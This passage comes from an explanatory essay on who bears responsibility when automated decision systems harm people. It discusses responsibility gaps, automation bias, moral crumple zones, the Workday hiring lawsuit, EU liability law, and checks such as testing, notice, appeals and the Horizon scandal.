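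3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
4. So when such a machine does harm in a way that nobody could predict, nobody is responsible.

Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he expected the gap to stay.

The third premise fits few of the systems described so far. Robodebt followed fixed steps, and Wells Fargo's tool used an inflated fee that an employee could have looked up. A credit score comes from data, but its formula normally stays the same between updates, so its maker can at least calculate the score a given applicant will get. An AI agent that works out its own steps fits the premise much better.

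The first premise is easier to attack. We would blame a man who let a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground, even though he couldn't predict whether it would bite or which child. Similarly, people choose to deploy a learning system, and they usually know it will make some mistakes they can't foresee. A bank is to blame if it knew its score would be wrong about some applicants and did too little to find or help them, even if it didn't predict that Nadia would be one of them.

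This reply works only when deploying the system was unreasonable or the people in charge deployed it carelessly. If a bank tests a learning system thoroughly, watches the results and corrects errors quickly, and the system still harms someone in a way that no expert had thought of, perhaps nobody is to blame. This gap is familiar from unforeseeable accidents with bridges and medicines. The bank may still owe the person money and an explanation.

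In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking them for reasons or demanding that they put things right, and that these remain possible when ordinary blame does not fit. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, writing in the same year, think responsibility gaps exist but that Matthias treated several different gaps as one. In some cases nobody is culpable. In others, nobody can explain a decision to the person affected, officials can't account for it to the public, or nobody feels obliged to prevent the harm. They propose designing the organisation along with the software, so that at least one person understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

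Nadia's bank has the last of these gaps in full. Everyone there assumed that checking the score for faults was somebody else's job.

### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people knew something, but each contributed so little that none seems responsible enough for the result. It differs from Matthias's gap, in which nobody could have known enough. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 for decisions inside governments, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in the 1990s.

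In Nadia's case, a data engineer coded the empty months as missed payments. A tester noted this, but a product manager moved the note to the appendix. A buyer at the bank skipped the appendix, the manager set the target, and Tom clicked "confirm". Each of the six can truthfully say that Nadia would have got her loan if any of the other five had done better.

That is true, but it is a bad excuse, because it also means that any one of them could have saved the loan, however small their part in the work. The six differ more in what they knew. The product manager had read the tester's note and chose to bury it, while the engineer may have reasonably expected testing to catch the problem.

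Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed to the harm and which excuses hold up. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what the person could know. He also rejected holding the whole organisation responsible, because that tends to leave no individual with a reason to behave differently. Examining each official's part takes a long investigation, which an organisation can avoid by paying. After Robodebt, the Commonwealth paid hundreds of millions of dollars, while individual officials faced much smaller consequences.

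Nissenbaum also warned against treating payment as a substitute for accountability. She listed other habits that hide responsibility for software, including accepting bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. An organisation with a reviewer can also blame the reviewer.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones*, published by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish in 2019, argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, people had to take control of a complicated system in confusing conditions, and much of the later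 attention went to their mistakes.

A bank can do this to its reviewers without planning to. Suppose Nadia complains, and an investigator finds that Tom confirmed the refusal after five minutes without looking at her statements. His name and the time are in the log, but the daily target is in an email that the investigator has no reason to open, and the vendor's warning is in an appendix. The bank apologises for a human error and sends Tom on a course, but the next month it goes on refusing people who have recently changed banks.

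So misplaced blame is unfair to Tom and also leaves the fault in place. One test is whether a competent colleague, with the same screen and the same five minutes, would probably have done the same. If so, retraining or replacing Tom will achieve little. If most of his colleagues would have caught the mistake, he is at fault in the ordinary way. Elish's idea is a warning about where blame tends to fall, and it doesn't excuse every operator.

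#### How responsible overseers feel

Faas and colleagues tested how decision support affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, the participant saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

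In the last video, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and these last three groups did not differ significantly. The number of options explained roughly 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers about their own responsibility (eta-squared, calculated from H = 98.87, p < .001). It explained about 3% for the responsibility they assigned to the AI system (H = 11.35). The paper's abstract describes the AI system's responsibility as unchanged, which is nearly right, but the results report a statistically significant effect. Judgments about the developer did not differ significantly.

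The single-option group also made the most accurate decisions, because the simulated AI always left the right action available until the last video. This makes the main result harder to interpret. People in that group may have seen only the final, unavoidable crash, while many in the other groups had probably crashed drones earlier by choosing badly. The questionnaire referred to "the crash" without specifying which one, so some people in the other groups may have felt more responsible because they had made mistakes.

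If they were thinking of the last crash, the result is stranger. Nobody could have prevented that crash, even with several options, yet those who had several felt responsible for it. Either way, how guilty a reviewer feels is a poor guide to whether she is to blame.

Every participant could also reject all the actions, but they did so only around 50 times in about 2,800 decisions. Faas and colleagues think rejecting was a "pseudo-choice", because it couldn't rescue the drone. A clerk has much the same choice if the only alternative to approving a refusal is to leave the case open with no one else to handle it.

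The experiment measured how participants judged themselves, whereas Elish is concerned with how outsiders judge them. These judgments may differ, since a reviewer with only one usable button may feel little responsibility and still take all the blame.

### Careless reviewers and trusting reviewers

Even with a usable way to refuse, a reviewer can wrongly accept an automated output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a weak and a strong form of this error. In weak automation bias, a person follows an automated cue without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person considers that evidence but follows the cue anyway, because they give the system more authority than their own judgment.

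In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. When its advice was wrong, errors of commission in simple cases rose by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with having no advice. Students made more errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

In one study, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, they replaced their own answer with a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 changes for the worse as strong automation bias.

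On this account, weak bias is a kind of negligence, and the reviewer is to blame for it as any careless person would be. If Tom has half an hour and doesn't open Nadia's statements, he has failed to take the care his job requires.

The fault in strong bias is less obvious, because the reviewer has done the reading. Suppose Tom reads the statements, sees that Nadia has made every payment, and refuses her because the score is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues would say that his reason concerns the score's general record and doesn't address the evidence about Nadia. The bank put a person there so that someone would treat the output as open to question. They argue that when decisions seriously affect people, a reviewer has a duty to use her own judgment and must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the case. She may still follow the output, but only after thinking critically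 about whether to.

#### Where the account is too strict

A reviewer can have good reasons to distrust her own opinion, like the earlier loan officer whose record was worse than the program's. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially where a system performs far better at tasks people can't check. They are also more careful in their example of a biased loan officer than in their definition. He reviews an applicant with irregular but legitimate income, thinks she is probably creditworthy without being confident, and knows that the program learned from data with too few gig workers. He is to blame far more because he has this specific reason to doubt the output than because he disagrees with it.

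The treatment of the pathologists is less convincing. Following the AI counts as bias in the 38 cases that turned out badly, but not in the 29 that turned out well. The pathologists could not tell at the time which kind of case they had. If a pathologist switched to the AI's answer for the same reason in both, she was equally careful in both. Outcomes can show that people trust a system too much on average, but blame for a single decision should depend on what the person knew when she made it.

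#### Outside bias, but not outside blame

Jovchevski and colleagues do not count mistakes as bias when people make them because of an unreasonable workload, since someone with no time to read the evidence does not really have access to it. They also treat separately people who defer to a system because their institution presses them to. One example is NarxCare, a system that US doctors consult when prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may face questions about overprescribing, and could in the worst case lose their licence. A doctor who complies for that reason is not biased, because she may not trust the system at all.

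The benefits clerk who stopped a woman's payments to avoid 20 minutes of paperwork, despite thinking the woman was honest, isn't automatically blameless. The clerk meets the knowledge condition better than any biased reviewer does, and her only defence is what would have happened to her if she had refused. Falling behind on a target is a weak defence for leaving someone without money, but the near-certain loss of her job would be a much stronger one. The distinction between weak and strong bias therefore covers errors of attention and trust. When people knowingly comply, we have to judge separately how much pressure they were under.

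The employer also shares the blame for strong bias if it encouraged the trust. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people come to see themselves as lesser authorities when an organisation presents a system as objective and requires a long justification for every departure from it. If that happened to Tom, the bank is partly responsible for his deference.

Holding reviewers accountable still has a practical purpose, since it can make them more careful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Skitka and others in which participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Other forms of accountability did not help. This supports blaming reviewers who have the time and information to do better, but reviewers who lack them can't read more in response to the threat of blame.

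### When a human choice breaks the chain

In court, the argument that a human accepted the output is usually a defence. The affected person sues the vendor, and the vendor replies that its customer made the decision. Lawyers then ask whether the customer's decision broke the chain of causation between the vendor's mistake and the harm.

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, examines how common-law judges decide who caused a harm when another person's act came between the first person's act and the harm. The later act tends to break the chain of causation if it was free, deliberate and informed. If a chemist sells correctly labelled poison and the buyer murders someone with it, the murder is the buyer's doing. If the chemist mislabels the bottle and a nurse relies on the label, her act does not break the chain, because she did not know what she was giving. Judges are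 also reluctant to find a break when the later act is just what the first person should have expected.

Tom's acceptance looks more like the nurse's act. He did not know about the empty months, and the vendor sells its score so that banks will follow it. If Tom had known that the score was wrong and refused Nadia because he disliked her, the vendor would have a much better defence. So the less a nominal reviewer knows about a score's faults, the less his decision protects the vendor.

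American courts apply a similar idea to prescription drugs. A manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides what to prescribe. The rule makes sense because the doctor receives the warning and has the training to use it. A vendor that wants the same treatment should have to show that the reviewer got an equally clear warning.

Even if Tom's act does not break the chain of causation, Nadia might still lose, because courts in many countries are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract, and she had none with the vendor.

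### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a vendor's responsibility is about hiring. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination on the basis of race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday answered that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it only supplied software.

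Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She took Mobley's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and considered whether they could make Workday liable. The federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because he said the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

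The judge did not think it mattered that a program did the work. She compared Workday to a company in an older case that had administered retirement benefits using mortality tables that gave men higher payments. A court held that company liable. Under Workday's argument, the company could have avoided liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable. This gap differs from the one Matthias described because the vendor in the hypothetical understands what its tool does. A court can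 close this gap by interpreting a statute.

The gap in the hypothetical is also narrower than it appears, because applicants could sue an employer over disparate impact even if the employer didn't know how the tool worked. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley's case now depends on this theory, since Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

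#### The fight over suing as a group

In May 2025 Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, after finding that Mobley had met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused most of another request to dismiss. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that she let claims under California law continue, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment.

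In September 2026, the applicants asked to sue Workday as a class for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the tools discriminate.

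Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. It says recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. If Workday wins on the age group, those people could still bring individual claims, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate or that Workday rejected anyone.

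The recruiters' involvement helps Workday because it supports the claim that someone else decided, and because a court would have to examine thousands of decisions by recruiters rather than one program. Few people would pay for a lawsuit over a single job they might not have got anyway, so a vendor could avoid most claims even if it would lose many of them at trial.

Whether the human step deserves this weight depends on what the recruiters did. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday said that its customers keep full control and that it designs its tools around human oversight. If recruiters read the applications and used the score as one fact among several, employers delegated little to Workday. If they almost never looked at people with low scores, the software effectively rejected those applicants. The second possibility is realistic, since volunteers in the Washington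 experiment readily followed biased recommendations, though they had little to lose by doing so.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every large employer rejects or ignores most applicants, with or without a biased tool. It would be more useful to compare how often each group of employers rejected, say, Black and white applicants with similar qualifications. Workday has a stronger argument about people its tools never scored, because a score can't have affected their results, whoever made the decision.

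### Two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI, but announced its withdrawal in early 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output.

The proposal excluded cases in which a system only gave information or advice and a person assessed it before acting. The drafters reasoned that the AI created no special difficulty in these cases, because a claimant could trace the harm to that person in the usual way. This reasoning is very close to the argument from acceptance. Nadia can easily find out that Tom refused her. She most needs help finding the reason for her score, which is in the vendor's documents, and the proposal would have helped her least with that.

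In their critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to say that a human was involved without saying what the human did. They also mention complaints from citizens' groups that the proposal protected commercial secrets better than claimants. A court might have ruled that a reviewer who has only a few seconds for each file does not assess anything, but the claimant would first have had to find out how the reviewer worked.

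The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless, so an injured person can get compensation without anyone settling who was to blame. If hospital software recommends a fatal dose and a nurse follows it, the family could pursue the manufacturer without proving negligence.

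Product liability has traditionally covered injury and property damage. Nadia's £900 in extra interest is neither, so she would probably need a different claim, perhaps under data protection or discrimination law. To bring one, she would have to learn that a score was used and that it counted her empty months against her, and the refusal letter may mention neither.

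## Checks beyond the reviewer: testing, notice and appeal

Nadia could have kept her £900 even if Tom had noticed nothing. Before buying the score, the bank could have tested it on people who had recently changed banks. Later, it could have reviewed a few hundred refusals together and asked why so many of those applicants had just moved their accounts. Or it could have told Nadia that her score included missed payments, and she would have known that she hadn't missed any. None of these checks depends on an employee spotting an error in a single file. Each misses problems that the others catch, so an organisation usually needs more than one.

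### Permission before use

Green thinks a government agency should need approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first write a report that justifies the algorithm and gives evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. The public or an elected body would then review the report and decide whether to approve the algorithm.

The report has to justify using the algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. For other uses, he asks how much the decision depends on discretion and how much trust the algorithm deserves. It deserves trust if someone has tested its accuracy and fairness on the specific task and outsiders can examine its code and data.

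| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or wholly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People alone decide |

Green models the approval stage on existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take comments and answer them, as US federal agencies already do when they make regulations.

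This kind of review is best at catching a bad rule. Robodebt's income averaging was wrong as written, and a public report that described it honestly would have let people like Professor Whiteford examine it before the first letter went out. But officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet, and they could have left it out of a public report too.

The proposal also has drawbacks, which Green mostly leaves implicit. Experiments and hearings take time, and errors continue under the old procedure in the meantime. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 90 claims a month, and a program would reduce that to 60. Delaying the program for a year leads to 360 extra wrong refusals. If the program would instead have raised the figure to 150, the same delay prevents 720. The office can't know which kind of program it has until it tests it, so it seems right that Green reserves the proposed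 procedure for high-stakes decisions.

Deciding how much discretion a decision needs is harder. Green considers algorithms suitable for pure prediction problems, but not for decisions that weigh a prediction against other things. The mid-Atlantic bail judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so their job looks like pure prediction. Someone who thinks a judge should also consider a defendant's children would put bail in the table's other column. The table's answer for bail therefore depends on a disagreement that the table can't settle.

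#### Testing people and program together

A vendor normally tests its program alone, but the outcomes for the people affected depend on the program and the staff together. Green therefore wants agencies to run experiments on how people work with the program, first with laypeople, who are cheap and easy to recruit, and then with the staff who will use it. He wrote in 2022 that no existing policy required such experiments before an algorithm went into use.

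In this invented test, an agency uses 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right answers.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 50 |
| Staff alone | 90 |
| Staff with the program | 65 |

Green sets two conditions for putting a program into use. The first is that it improves the staff's decisions, which this program does. The second is that people can do the overseeing expected of them, and here they can't, because the staff add more mistakes than they remove. The agency therefore can't present the staff as a safeguard, and under Green's proposal it shouldn't use the program yet. The agency needs all three rows to check both conditions. The vendor's figure of 50 describes an arrangement the agency won't use.

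The bail trials in Dane County and Utah tested judges and tools together on real cases. Testing the tool alone could not have shown how little it improved the accuracy of the Dane County judge's decisions.

A joint test catches a program that is accurate when tested alone but of little use to the people who work with it. It will miss faults that affect too few people to appear among the test cases. Its results can also go out of date because, as Green notes, judges' use of algorithms can change over time.

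### Checking while the program runs

Planted errors, like the fictional weapons that airports insert into X-ray images, test whether reviewers are still catching mistakes. If clerks reverse 70 of 100 planted wrong outputs, the true rate at which they catch such errors is probably between 60% and 79%, a range narrow enough for most purposes.

It is harder to measure how often the clerks reverse correct outputs. If they reverse three of 100 planted correct outputs, the true rate could be from under 1% to over 8%. When 5% of the program's outputs are wrong, these clerks introduce as many mistakes as they correct if they reverse about 3.7% of the correct outputs. That rate falls within the range, so the test can't show whether the clerks reduce mistakes or add to them.

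The agency can get a better answer from its own records. Overriding the program reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are correct. To check this, the agency could draw 100 overrides from its log and give the files to an experienced colleague, without saying what the program or the first reviewer decided. If the colleague agrees with the reviewer in 80 of them, the overrides are probably reducing mistakes.

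The log has to include acceptances as well as overrides. Checking a sample of acceptances shows which wrong outputs reviewers are letting through, including kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. Green also wants agencies to track overrides for racial disparities. A clerk who gives white claimants the benefit of the doubt more often than Black claimants may have a decent reason in every file, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at the files together.

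#### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

An agency's paperwork rules can weaken its own checks. The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step in a migrant's case, which may include deportation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

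Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and spends five minutes explaining each one she disagrees with. She spends an hour writing if she disagrees with 12, and no time if she accepts all 60.

The Home Office disputes that the tool decides anything. In a statement quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the department said that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. That may be true, but even without targets, officials could prefer the answer that takes less work. The design gives them a reason to accept too many recommendations, but someone would have to check a sample of cases to show that they do.

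Lawyers for people in immigration detention, quoted by Privacy International, report that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without recording any reasons. This makes the decisions harder for detainees to challenge and for managers to audit. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool on 18 August 2025, according to its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

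A fairer rule would ask for the same thing whether the official agrees or disagrees, such as one fact from the file that supports the decision. Writing 60 of these at a minute each would also take an hour, but officials would no longer save time by agreeing. Some would soon paste in the same sentence every time, so the agency would still need to read a sample.

#### Where a correction goes

If a reviewer notices a mistake in a record but nobody corrects it, the next reviewer will meet the same mistake. The Home Office overlooked the need for corrections when it replaced a border control system with Helios in October 2024. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* explains that a dedicated team used to correct wrong records in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and the department had set up no proper way to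 report errors. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

The Home Office opened a temporary reporting channel in October 2025. By March 2026 border officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents through it, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Meanwhile, wrong records had led officers to detain people for additional checks. Officers could probably spot mistakes just as well before the channel opened, but many did not know where to report them.

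A Dutch city may have a similar problem with its welfare software. Its program, Avola, applies coded legal rules to advise caseworkers on whether someone qualifies for benefits. The city lists Avola in its algorithm register, a public catalogue of the programs it uses. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues asked eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups about the register (*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, 2026). Six of them also mapped who controls Avola and who hears about its mistakes. The researchers then worked out how those controls might fail.

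The register's entry confirms that the city assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but gives no findings. The researchers were able to read the assessment itself. The city did not track error rates, and where the form asked about them, the answer was that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compiles them, 50 people could complain about the same misread rule to different caseworkers, who could each treat it as an isolated mistake.

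De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and their accounts of how it might go wrong are hypothetical. They also acknowledge that the developer may test it thoroughly even if the city has no record of this. But the city can't know that its errors are marginal if it can't quantify them. One participant suspected that caseworkers have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's advice, which would give them the same reason to agree as IPIC's users have.

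Better interfaces solve only part of this problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on the answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference.

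The researchers changed the interface for the last few weeks. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and tutors liked a feature for sharing cases with each other. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, with good reason, because it went into only one update of the assistant. Eight tutors in one course are too few to generalise from, but it seems clear that an organisation that wants people to keep looking for mistakes should tell them what it did about the last ones they found.

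The filter would also make auditing harder. If tutors pick the conversations that look interesting, the share of bad answers they find is a poor guide to the share in all conversations. An organisation that wants to estimate its overall error rate has to choose some cases at random.

### Telling the person why

People affected by a decision often know things that no reviewer does. Nadia knows she never missed a payment, and the shop worker pursued by Robodebt knew when she had earned her money. But they can correct a mistake only if someone tells them that the decision went against them and what it was based on.

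Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant why, in an adverse action notice. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that the notice must give specific reasons, include the main ones, and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The regulator says applicants can use these reasons to improve their credit and to get lenders' mistakes corrected.

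For the second use, the wording matters a great deal. If a bank told Nadia "missed payments in March and April", she could check that against her bank statements, whereas "insufficient credit score" would give her nothing to check.

The CFPB's guidance has changed more than the duty itself. In May 2025 the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on lenders that use complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, and it has since archived the 2023 circular on its website. But the duty comes from the statute and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, and none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns notices. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the agency also issued a new circular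 on 5 May 2026, reminding lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use machine learning.

One of the three changes does affect how much a notice can achieve. The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, the theory Mobley's case against Workday depends on. A woman refused credit can find a false fact in her notice, but she can't tell from one letter that the lender's formula refuses far more people of her race than it needs to. Finding that requires comparing thousands of decisions, and lenders now have one less legal reason to do it.

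Notice also reaches only some of the people affected. Someone who wrongly gets a loan has no reason to complain, so complaints reveal only the mistakes that go against the applicant. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that decisions are correct when people don't know what happened to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that the ICO thought travellers might not have complained about the border checks because the Home Office never told them the real cause.

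### Holding off the harm

Notice is more useful if it arrives before payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments, since they may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how much a hearing would help, and what the extra procedure would cost the government.

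The likelihood of a mistake matters more than people might expect. Suppose a program recommends stopping the benefits of 1,000 people who each receive £100 a week, and the agency gives them four weeks to object before it stops the payments.

| Invented example | 5% of outputs wrong | 40% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who should keep their benefit | 50 | 400 |
| People paid £400 they are not owed | 950 | 600 |
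| Cost of waiting | £380,000 | £240,000 |
| Cost per person protected | £7,600 | £600 |

With the more accurate program, the agency might reasonably keep paying only those who object. If 100 people do, waiting costs it at most £40,000. But people who can't understand the letter, or never receive it, would lose their payments on the original date. Robodebt and MiDAS both treated silence as confirming the program's result, and a longer deadline doesn't help anyone whose letter went to an old address.

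The case for waiting is strongest when nobody can undo the harm. Wells Fargo could send Debora Granja a cheque in 2018, but it could not easily return her house. Waiting doesn't help someone who has been refused a loan, because the harm is going without the money. That applicant needs a fast answer instead.

### What appeals reveal

Organisations sometimes point to how few people appeal as a sign that their decisions are sound. In an invented example, people appeal 10% of an agency's refusals, and 80% of those appeals succeed.

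| Of every 100 refusals | |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 8 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2 |
| Never appealed | 90 |

Suppose an agency refuses 100 applications, 10 of the applicants appeal, and 8 win. If the appeal body is always right, at least 8% of the refusals were wrong. The 90 refusals that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the true figure could be as high as 98%. An agency that reports "only 8% of our refusals are overturned" is giving the lowest possible error rate.

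Real figures can be similar. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover, and they often require approval before treatment. For 2023, the health research organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests, and the plans partly or wholly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. By the same arithmetic, between about 10% and 98% of all denials were at least partly wrong.

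Even the lower figure may include denials that were reasonable given the records the plan had at the time, since a plan can reverse a denial after the doctor sends a missing test result. The figures also cover all denials, whether they came from software or an employee, so they don't measure how well any program works.

The 80% error rate among the invented agency's appealed refusals is probably higher than the rate among all its refusals, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some people with very strong cases are too ill, busy or frightened to appeal, so the error rate among the 90% who don't could still be considerable. The agency can estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals. If it reopens 200 and finds 30 wrong, that suggests about 13.5 wrong refusals among the 90 unappealed in every 100. Adding the 8 found wrong on appeal gives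 an overall error rate of about 21.5%.

Appeals also correct people's cases one at a time, so Robodebt could continue even after the tribunal had repeatedly ruled against it. A successful appeal would have done more good if it had required the government to check everyone else's file for the same fault.

### Proving the computer wrong

An appeal does little good if the person has to disprove a record that only the other side can inspect. The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is a severe example. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by mostly self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, and some went to prison.

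Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament removed that requirement, courts presumed that the computer had been working properly unless the defendant produced some evidence of a fault, in which case the prosecution had to prove there was none. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have contained such evidence. A sub-postmaster who asked for them could expect to be told that she hadn't identified a fault, but she needed the records to identify one.

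The fact that computers usually work is weak support for the presumption, because a court hears only about the branches where money seems to be missing. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches and each month wrongly reports a shortfall at one in every 1,000. It is right 99.9% of the time and still produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal from 60 branches a year, software errors account for two-thirds of the reported shortfalls.

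In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Individual appeals were taking so long that the government stopped relying on them, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions at once.

An unchecked record can do people serious harm even when no one is prosecuted. Since the end of 2024, most migrants in Britain have had to prove their immigration status online through an eVisa. The Home Office's system generates the eVisa afresh each time by searching dozens of databases. Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* (2026) describes two people who could not prove their status, one for six months and the other for nine, because the system had locked them out or showed wrong information. The Home Office refuses to issue any other proof, even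 while it is correcting an error. The High Court dismissed the pair's challenge to that policy in March 2026.

The number of people affected by eVisa errors is uncertain. The Home Office told Computer Weekly that it had issued more than 10 million eVisas and that the vast majority of people had no problems (*Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors*). Its helpline took 41,000 calls in November 2025, though some callers may only have forgotten a password. A temporary paper certificate would protect people however many are affected, without requiring them to prove first that the database was wrong.

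### Whether the person has a say

A deeper objection is that someone can have notice, reasons and an appeal, and still have no influence over what matters most to her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that change a person's life and are hard to undo. The illusion arises when someone seems to make such a choice, but a system has already determined which futures look realistic. To an observer, a person who follows a recommendation or doesn't appeal a decision seems to have agreed to it.

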